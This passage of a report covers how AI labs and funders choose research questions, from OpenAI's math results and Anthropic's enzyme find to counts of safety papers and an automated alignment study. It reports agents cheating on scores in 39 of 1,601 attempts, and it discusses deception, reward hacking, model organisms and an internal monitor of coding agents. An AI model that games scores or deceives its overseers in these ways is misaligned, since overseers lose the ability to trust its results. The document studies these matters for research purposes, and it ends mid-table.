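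Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing power. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for between $400,000 and $4 million. A mathematics department could afford to try the few dozen problems it cared about most, but it had no access to the unreleased model. OpenAI therefore controlled these questions because it owned the model, not because it outspent everyone else.

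OpenAI used this control to attempt obscure problems as well as celebrated ones. A company has little reason to leave out the obscure ones when each attempt costs a few hundred dollars. About three-quarters of the problems OpenAI solved were not on the top-500 list, and some had probably received little attention for years.

Mathematicians objected more to how OpenAI shared the results than to which problems it chose. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, points out that other people have to check the manuscripts. Within two days OpenAI had revised more than a dozen of them and removed three. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that the company had not explained its procedure. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that it published statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries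 of the model's reasoning, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. A month later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) still described problems caused by a lack of transparency.

These complaints concern the research agenda as well as professional courtesy. Mathematicians who spend the next few years reading the manuscripts will be studying whatever problems OpenAI's model happened to solve. Those who prefer to work on something else will struggle to judge which of the remaining 3,600 or so problems are truly hard without knowing how the model approached them.

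OpenAI changed its method on October 26, when it announced three more results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to make sense of them. One result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. Another result establishes the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

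The third is a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, whatever algorithm is used. Hundreds of papers rely on it to argue that other problems are hard, including some in biology and database design. *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to check and explain the proof.

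The shepherds gave the peer community some influence over the last of the three decisions, what happens to a result, but none over the first two. OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, and the company produced a computer-checked version of the proof the next day, before contacting experts in the field.

### Anthropic's search for enzymes

Anthropic formed a molecular biology group in the spring of 2026 and built it a laboratory. The group wanted to find out whether general AI models could make discoveries like CRISPR more systematic, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA.

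*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. In a single brief, Anthropic's scientists asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents could search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent people 19 reports.

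The discovery that Anthropic announced came from a tangent an agent followed during its research. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, the agent noticed a repeating pattern "by eye." It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the laboratory and found that cells copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs, whose function is still unknown.

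Anthropic chose the area and a broad question, the agents chose what to look at within it, and people decided which reports deserved an experiment. These agents had more freedom than the ones that attempted OpenAI's listed problems, and the result depended on that freedom, since nobody had asked about that stretch of DNA. But Anthropic had picked the database and the family of enzymes, and an agent looking for reverse transcriptases in viruses that infect bacteria is unlikely to end up studying an unrelated subject such as malaria.

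Some biologists thought Anthropic had oversold the result. In MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), one of them objects that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than learning what it does. Learning that takes experiments, and Anthropic owns the laboratory that will decide how many to run.

### What makes a problem attractive to a frontier lab

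Neither company has published a full account of how it chooses problems, but their choices suggest that fame, quick checking and commercial use all matter.

A famous problem brings an AI company publicity that would be hard to buy. OpenAI's post about the October 6 release drew 15.2 million views on X. The Navier–Stokes problem also carries a million-dollar prize, but for a company of OpenAI's size the prize is worth much less than the attention. Famous problems are also good tests of a model, because many capable people have already failed to solve them. OpenAI says it keeps running its internal models on mathematics and other sciences partly to test them.

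When ideas can be checked quickly, a company can try thousands and discard the bad ones. Anthropic writes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics.

Commercial use is clearest in biology. Anthropic lists drug development and molecular biology among the subjects of its internal research. According to R&D World, it paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-employee start-up that built AI tools for planning drug development. The enzyme project has no product yet. But restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific sequences, and the heat-resistant enzyme used in PCR tests also began as curiosities of nature, and both became the basis of large industries.

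| Problem | Famous | Quick to check | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | Among mathematicians | Yes, by computer | None obvious |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Among computer scientists | Yes, by computer | Possibly faster algorithms |
| Obscure problems among the 372 | No | Often, by computer | None obvious |
| Enzyme system with DNA repeats | No | Partly, in Anthropic's laboratory | Possibly tools for editing DNA |
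| How soil bacteria signal (the earlier farming example) | No | No, needs slow experiments | None for the payer |

The obscure mathematical problems are the most encouraging case for neglected questions, because a lab worked on them without expecting fame or profit. It could do this because each attempt cost little and a computer could check much of the work. The soil bacteria question has neither advantage. A handful of published cases can't establish a rule, though, and the companies may be working on other kinds of problems in private.

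### Start-ups with automated laboratories

Several start-ups are building laboratories that machines can run, to try to remove the delay that experiments cause. Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million from investors, and one of its first goals was to find new superconductors. Lila Sciences works on medicines, chemicals and materials, and has a project in ARIA's program called AI NanoScientist.

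These fields have standardized samples and procedures that suit automated laboratories, and they also have large potential markets. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on equipment needs results it can sell.

Start-ups could still widen the choice of questions if they sold laboratory time. A charity interested in sleeping sickness could then pay an automated laboratory to test compounds without building its own. ARIA's program already pairs outside scientists with companies. Edison Scientific, for example, is working with a researcher at University College London on why lysosomes, the parts of a cell that break down waste, fail with age. If the start-ups keep their laboratories for their own products, the charity will be no better off.

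### How AI companies divide their computing power

Science for its own sake competes with AI companies' research on their own models. Epoch AI's estimate of the size of that research, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), separates the final training run, which produces a released model, from all other computing for research and development. This other computing includes small trial runs, the production of artificial training data, basic research, and unreleased models. The figures exclude the cost of serving customers.

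| Company | Period | Spending on computing power for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run by dividing the number of calculations in the run by the number a processor actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the processor's hourly price. For example, if processors capable of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second ran at only a quarter of that speed, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would take about 1.1 million processor-hours and cost roughly $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

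The speed and the price are both uncertain, and some companies don't reveal how large their runs were. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the Hailuo family of models and falls to about 12 percent without it. The shares also measure spending. Experiments tend to leave processors idle more often than a final run does, so they account for a smaller part of the computing than of the spending.

Even so, all three companies spent most of this money on finding out what works. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion this way in 2024, more than the world spent on research into neglected diseases in 2023. The company chose what to explore, and most of its choices presumably concerned how to make better models.

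Even at $4 million, trying all 4,000 mathematics problems would have cost less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on computing power for research and development in 2024. This helps explain how a company with competitors can fund curiosity-driven research on a scale that once took a monopoly like Bell's. It also means that outside science will get a large share of the computing power only if it becomes far more valuable to the company than good publicity.

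The exploration may also set the direction for other companies. Denain and Wu reason that a follower can learn which ideas worked at the frontier and skip much of the searching, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to establish whether it holds. If it does, a few leading labs choose which ideas get an expensive test, and many others build on the ones that succeed.

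### Outside researchers with questions of their own

People outside these organizations have also used AI on problems they chose themselves. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. In February 2026 he described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it in a few hours, after about thirty rounds of exploration. Jeannot, who reports the case, offers it as evidence of what AI can do, but it also counts against his fear of capture, because Knuth chose the question and Anthropic had no part in the decision.

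OpenAI describes a similar case in which a researcher used ChatGPT to settle an open problem about Nesterov acceleration, a method that helps algorithms reach a good solution faster. The work took three late-night sessions, and he checked the proof himself. He later joined OpenAI to work on artificial training data.

Companies and admirers of AI are more likely to report successes like these than failures, so their reports are poor evidence of how often such attempts work. But a researcher can repeat the attempts cheaply. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to its frontier models through *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. That is far more people than any frontier lab employs, and each can ask about something different. OpenAI selects the participating institutions but doesn't assign the questions.

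The most ambitious projects remain expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 hours of processor time over two days in one protein-design experiment. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, the full 12,500 hours would cost about $19,000 to $38,000. A lone researcher could not afford this, though a well-funded laboratory occasionally could.

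Outsiders also have to wait for the best models. Knuth used one that anyone could buy, but the model behind OpenAI's October results was still internal when it worked through the list of 4,000. OpenAI says it is preparing to release that model. By the time it does, the company will have had the first attempt at every problem it thought worth trying. Outsiders will start with what is left and any questions OpenAI never thought of.

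Researchers who use a company's model also reveal their questions to that company. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern Anthropic announced in September. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that he had regularly discussed his work with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations, which Anthropic denies. Two groups searching the same kind of data could easily find the same thing, and nothing public shows that his conversations played any part. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Mestre nevertheless decided to stop using Claude. Researchers who share his suspicion could keep their questions private by running an openly available model on their own computers, but they would give up some capability.

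## Counts of AI safety research: what is studied and who pays

Several groups have reasons to fund research on safety-relevant questions. AI companies need models that behave well enough to sell, universities let academics pursue what interests them, and some donors and governments fund safety research because they fear the technology. Recent counts of published papers show which questions these funders together support and which they leave out.

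### A fast-growing field

A 2026 classification covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of them as mainly about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3 percent (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3 percent (999 papers) in 2026, even though the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

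In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found a similar rise, from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, across ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The two counts share many papers, use similar definitions and rely on language models from the same company, so they could also share errors. But when Silva had another company's model repeat the screening on a sample, the two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all.

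Both counts include only work on preventing misuse, unintended goals and loss of control in highly capable systems. A broader definition of safety gives a larger count. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched for safety and ethics keywords and found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Its safety group included general work on making AI systems robust and explainable, which Silva classified separately.

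### Most papers are on a few subjects

The narrow counts also show how unevenly researchers spread their work. The table leaves out a few small categories.

| Subject | What researchers try to do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
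| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand hostile inputs | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models on tasks people can't easily judge | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could help cause serious harm | 55 | 11 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
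| Scheming and deception | Detect models that hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Define ideas such as agency mathematically | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it had bad aims | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 5 | 3 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 1 |

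The top four subjects make up 73 percent of the papers at the three conferences. The bottom six make up about 5 percent there and 3.5 percent in Silva's count. The numbers for small subjects are unreliable. For example, the three-conference count has five times as many dangerous-capability evaluations as Silva's, perhaps because it includes 2026 or because its model sorted borderline papers differently. But correcting any plausible error would still leave control and model organisms as minor subjects at these conferences.

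Silva points out that very little of this work addresses the catastrophes behind much of the public concern about AI. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risks account for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted. Research on other subjects may still help prevent catastrophes, since a good method for reading a model's internal workings could expose a scheming model.

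A subject with few papers is neglected only if its questions are worth the resources needed to answer them. Expert opinion is the best available guide to that. Multi-agent safety did well in *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank research directions, so there is a strong case that it is neglected. The case for agent foundations is weaker, because the same experts preferred concrete work to abstract theory, at least for near-term progress. Delaney, Guest and Williams note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which long led research on agent foundations, has moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The survey was too small to give clear results for every subject, and experts may undervalue theory because it rarely produces results quickly. Still, researchers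 may have avoided some of these subjects for good reasons.

### What conference counts miss

Much safety research never reaches a major conference and appears instead in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. Anthropic publishes many alignment studies only on its own website. A search for safety phrases found 3,813 preprints from 2025, about five times the 744 safety papers at the three conferences that year, though some of the gap comes from the search's looser method.

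The omission matters most for subjects that companies study for their own use, such as control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a powerful model reads everything the company's internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Building such a system takes research on control, whether or not OpenAI submits it to a conference, so the count of nine conference papers may understate how much work is done on the subject.

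Counts can also miss safety research that is labeled as something else. None of Silva's 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, and only 8 mention race, partly because Silva's rules assign most research on social bias to ethics. Yet some of the ethics papers study safety methods, and they report that filters for toxic language and some alignment training harm people who use African American English. A safety specialist who reads only safety papers might miss these findings.

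### Who pays for the work

Most of the growth has come from people outside the organizations set up to work on AI safety. The three-conference count records whether each paper has a link to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link, and in 2026, 150 of the 954 that could be checked did. Papers with no known link made up about 85 percent of the increase. The check missed an estimated tenth of affiliations, too few to change this result.

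The count does not show who paid these researchers, but university salaries and general research grants probably covered much of their work. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a peer community will take up safety questions without a specialist funder. However, these researchers wrote about three-quarters of the safety papers over the whole period, so they must also be largely responsible for the crowding into a few subjects.

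Companies' published safety research does not appear to have kept up with the field. The Future of Life Institute, which is also a small funder of safety research, keeps a list of company papers relevant to extreme risks. From 2023 to May 2026, it includes 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The combined total was 40 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled. The first five months of 2026 added 24 more, a somewhat faster pace. The list is short and chosen by hand, so it is a rough measure.

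Most philanthropic support comes from very few sources. Conference papers credit Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) 120 times and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, 10 times. In a compilation of 79 grants and government programs up to mid-2026, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 77 percent of the $415 million from philanthropists. Governments account for another $339 million, mostly since 2023, though part of that is announced budgets that they may not have spent.

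Specialist donors matter less for popular subjects. Interpretability produced more conference papers than any other subject, though only about $1 million of the grants went specifically to it. General grants to research organizations paid for some of that work, but companies and universities also had their own reasons to do it. Agent foundations and AI governance received more money than their number of preprints would suggest. This spending makes sense for a donor who wants to fill gaps, but it leaves those subjects vulnerable if the donor loses interest or runs out of money.

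AI safety research has already lost one funder suddenly. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, made named grants of $18.7 million for AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money. Research on neglected diseases is also vulnerable to the loss of a single funder because it relies so heavily on the Gates Foundation.

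### What companies had reason to study

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which subjects companies would leave to others. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each subject, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

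Training models on human feedback did well on all three counts. It makes chatbots less likely to offend people or give illegal advice, and much better at following requests. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about this kind of training and none were about multi-agent safety. If trading agents from two companies together cause a market crash, outsiders will struggle to decide whose agent was at fault, so preventing the crash would do little to protect either company's reputation. Regulators would also struggle to assign responsibility.

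Research on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately built to have a harmful trait such as deception, could hurt the company that does it. News that a company is building deceptive AI might alarm the public, and a convincing demonstration might bring new regulation. If one of the company's products later caused harm, a court could more easily find it negligent because it had known about the danger.

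Delaney and colleagues expected these incentives to stay weak for three subjects and thought work on several others might grow:

| Subject | Company papers, 2022–2024 | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Incentives stay weak | Still rare at conferences |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | Incentives stay weak | Agent foundations, one part of it, still rare at conferences |
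| Model organisms | 1 | Incentives stay weak | Almost absent from conferences, but Anthropic kept working on them |
| Control | 0 | Some growth if outsiders show that it works | Almost absent from conferences, but OpenAI uses it internally |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some growth if models start to show it | A few dozen conference papers on the related subject of scheming |

The conference counts are a weak test of these predictions, because the predictions concerned companies and at most about a tenth of the safety papers at the three conferences had an author from any of the three companies. The original data were also incomplete. Arthur Conmy reported in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post that shared the study, that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period.

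The record on model organisms is the most informative because it shows a company acting against its apparent interests. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which it gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. It also pays outside fellows to work on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic's researchers pioneered the subject and might continue despite the incentives, but they left companies' values out of the analysis because they could not tell how values would affect particular choices. If the staff's values explain the work, automation could make it less secure.

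Incentives can also affect the quality of research on a popular subject. Companies have reason to develop safety evaluations, since regulators increasingly require them, but also to develop ones their models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for evaluations regardless of how many the companies produce.

### Why academics leave the same gaps

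In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined how much research covers what happens after companies release their models. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 of them about safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search found high-stakes matters such as medical use, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors in only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'.

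Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. Suppose a company studies whether its chatbot makes lonely teenagers dependent on it. A worrying result could prompt regulation, drive away customers and help people who sue the company. The company also holds the conversation logs that would best answer the question, so it can prevent anyone else from finding out by keeping them private. Families have sued Character.ai, alleging that it designed its chatbots to be addictive and that the chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Yet the search found only 22 papers on how AI systems influence people's behavior, 6 of them from companies, and none dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots.

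Academics have no chatbot to protect and still wrote little about these risks, which weakens this argument. Some details do fit the commercial explanation. Factual accuracy makes a product more useful, and its share of the companies' papers was twice its share of the universities'. Without that topic, the shares are about 3 percent for companies and 5 percent for universities. The companies therefore show less interest in risks that could embarrass them, just as food companies favored research on nutrients they could sell. But even if the companies had matched the universities, 94 percent of their papers would have been about something else.

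Strauss and colleagues stress lack of data, which may explain part of the academics' behavior but not all of it, because anyone can test how a public chatbot answers medical questions. Academics may also follow the companies' lead. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities', and a young researcher who wants attention or a job at a frontier lab has reason to work on the same problems. Some subjects also suit academic research. Interpretability, for instance, doesn't require the largest models and produces results that are easy to publish.

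The keyword search probably undercounts this research. It included "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient," so it would miss a paper about how patients use chatbots unless another keyword appeared. The sample also leaves out most of the world's universities. The findings establish that little of this work comes from the leading institutions, but nobody knows what the right percentage would be.

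### Four causes of neglect

Commercial incentives are therefore only part of the explanation. A safety question can go unanswered because the answer has no product value, because the answer would be unwelcome, because nobody can measure success, or because researchers can't get the data. The causes often overlap, as this rough sorting of five questions shows:

| Question | No product value | Unwelcome answer | No measure of success | No access to data |
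|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mean, mathematically, for a system to have a goal? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Can training remove deception that researchers built into a model? | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| What happens when different companies' agents interact? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Do chatbots make their users dependent? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can AI systems suffer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

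A lack of product value is the easiest of these to overcome, because academics or donors can pay for the research instead. Britain's ARIA has put £59 million into one form of safety by design, the search for AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe. Companies had published almost nothing on it. Multi-agent safety may gain product value without outside help, because customers will want agents that can deal with other companies' agents.

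A company that fears the answer to a question won't pay to study it just because research gets cheaper, as with the seed coating that might kill bees. AI welfare could be such a question, since evidence that models suffer might limit how companies can use them. But companies don't always avoid such subjects. Anthropic's fellowship program, for example, includes model welfare.

The lack of a way to measure progress deters academics as much as companies. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as scores on a standard test, while about 1 percent study people. A researcher with a new defense against attacks can show that it stops 90 percent of them instead of 70. No comparable score exists for a better definition of agency, and no accepted test can detect suffering in a model. Automated alignment researchers could make this imbalance worse if they work best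 on problems where progress can be scored.

Companies have more direct control over access to data than over the other causes. Only 0.8 percent of Silva's safety papers draw on deployed systems and 0.4 percent audit one. Even among ethics papers, which are much more concerned with effects on people, the figures are just under 5 percent each. Anthropic and OpenAI typically offer outside safety researchers up to $1,000 of free model use, which the median OpenAI researcher would have used up in less than two days in August 2026. They reserve deeper access for a few partners that test models. Anyone can study the internal workings of openly available models from companies such as DeepSeek, but this doesn't show how millions of people use a company's chatbot. To study that, outsiders would need users' conversations, which they don't have, however many AI agents they use.

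## Automated safety research: what it can do and who decides to run it

AI agents can already make quick progress on safety problems that come with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated alignment researchers work on ten known faults in AI models. The agents found training methods that reduced all ten, and did about as well when they chose their own starting point as when a person chose it. But people had picked the faults, and the work took place in an Anthropic fellowship program.

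### How the agents searched for fixes

The agents tried to stop models from stating things they otherwise treat as false (deception), agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy) and making claims that their source doesn't support (hallucination). They also tried to reduce power-seeking, social bias, privacy violations and overconfidence. The other faults were obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in a document, and exploiting flaws in how people measure success (reward hacking).

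For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked a small, openly available model with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed earlier research. Five more, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly chose a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for all five agents to read, much as everyone working on Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle watches what the others place. In a test on sycophancy, hiding the agents' results from one another cut their score from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though each condition was run only once.

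The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes:

- share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each one. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the shares' product. Closing half the gap on all three gives 0.5, but closing 90% of it on two and none on the third gives zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the score on one benchmark and ignoring another.

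The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault entirely secret. On the secret benchmarks, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up when another AI model tried to provoke the fault in conversation. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning a method hoping for a lucky score, but none of the winning methods came from cheating.

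The fixes may have had side effects. The study disqualified any method that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. All ten winning methods still lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the tests were too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

Another experiment came closer to how an AI company might use these agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tried to reduce all ten faults at once. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the fully trained version Anthropic released.

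### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for proposals. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each proposal and produced 30, covering seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues then trained the models as the proposals described.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

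The comparison favored the agents, which saw a score after every attempt, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it and could not revise it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for side effects. This may reflect the lack of testing and revision more than the researchers' ability.

The agents also had more chances to get a lucky score, because their result for each fault is the best of roughly 150 methods. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would look about 13 points better than it really was, while the best of four would look about 5 points better. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

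The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. The $4 covers only the use of Claude. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and giving each of them a processor at $3 an hour would add $720. A full search would then cost about $1,700 and produce about 150 tested ideas, while one untested human proposal, which took eight hours, cost $1,200.

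Chen and colleagues tested whether human ideas could still be valuable as starting points. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Agents given a human idea had to test it faithfully first, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

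The deception results suggest why. The best human idea and the best agent method were nearly the same. Both involved training the model to answer a question under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting true statements too.

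Both groups of agents had read the same published research and mostly applied what it recommended. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed one existing approach. The experiment therefore shows that agents need little guidance on a problem that safety researchers have already studied. A fault that no one has published research on would be a harder test.

### People had already set the agenda

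The 30 human ideas were about how to fix a fault. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults themselves, without asking the agents which ones mattered. They picked faults that researchers had studied widely and that a model in public use could plausibly show. Each fault also needed several benchmarks, most of which other researchers had built. People read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark before admitting it. They left out benchmarks on which the model scored above 0.9 or below 0.05, since a very low score might reflect a lack of ability.

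This division of labor gives influence to whoever builds the benchmarks. An earlier Anthropic study concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. A university team could therefore put a question on the agenda without owning the hardware to research it. If the team published good tests of whether chatbots make their users dependent, anyone with $1,700 could start an automated search for a fix.

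One benchmark would not be enough, however. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for only one, the resulting fix did not carry over to other tests. Agents need several independent measures before they can work reliably on a neglected question, and building those measures still takes careful human work.

### Questions without a score

An AI agent working on sycophancy learns within hours whether its idea worked, because it can measure the result. Work on a mathematical definition of agency has no score to improve, so the agent's owner can't easily use the results to train better agents or show a manager what the computing power produced. Additional computing power is therefore likely to go to research with measurable progress.

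Agents that improve by raising a score also can't start on new dangers that have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures lack benchmarks because they have only just appeared in the most advanced models, or because they were too minor in weaker ones to be worth measuring.

A company could assign agents to such questions anyway, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that their results would contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Agents under pressure to satisfy reviewers will tend to produce the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Those mistakes may not look like human ones, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.

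Agents built on the same model may also miss the same errors. If ten reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of missing an error and judge independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, the chance is still 30 percent. Ten favorable reviews could therefore make a company far more confident that a model was safe than the evidence justified.

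Sometimes researchers measure the wrong thing. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. Engineers were checking whether the automation met its specification, and it took researchers from outside the field to ask whether pilots understood what the automation was doing.

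There are also grounds for optimism. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that agents could start with measurable safety research and use it to improve how people judge everything else. For instance, they could test ways to supervise work that people can't fully follow, or to catch models that deliberately mislead people. A commenter on the LessWrong version adds that commercial pressure will help, because companies will want agents that are good at the conceptual thinking that ordinary science also needs.

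Both points are plausible. If they are right, agents would be more useful for questions without a score, but that wouldn't make a company more likely to ask those questions. For example, a company whose agent has learned to think clearly about concepts in chemistry can still use it only for chemistry.

### Which research will speed up first?

The order in which AI speeds up different kinds of research could matter a great deal. If capabilities research, which makes AI models more powerful, becomes ten times faster while safety research continues at its old pace, companies could build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. If safety research speeds up first, some solutions could be ready before they are needed.

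The researcher Jan Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will see a tenfold speedup before safety research does. Wehner rated five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research on seven factors, such as how clearly researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, and combined the ratings into a score that is higher for areas where automation should help sooner.

| Research area | Type | Score out of 10 |
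|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| More efficient training and use of models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Further training of finished base models | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 5.93 |
| Control | Safety | 5.78 |
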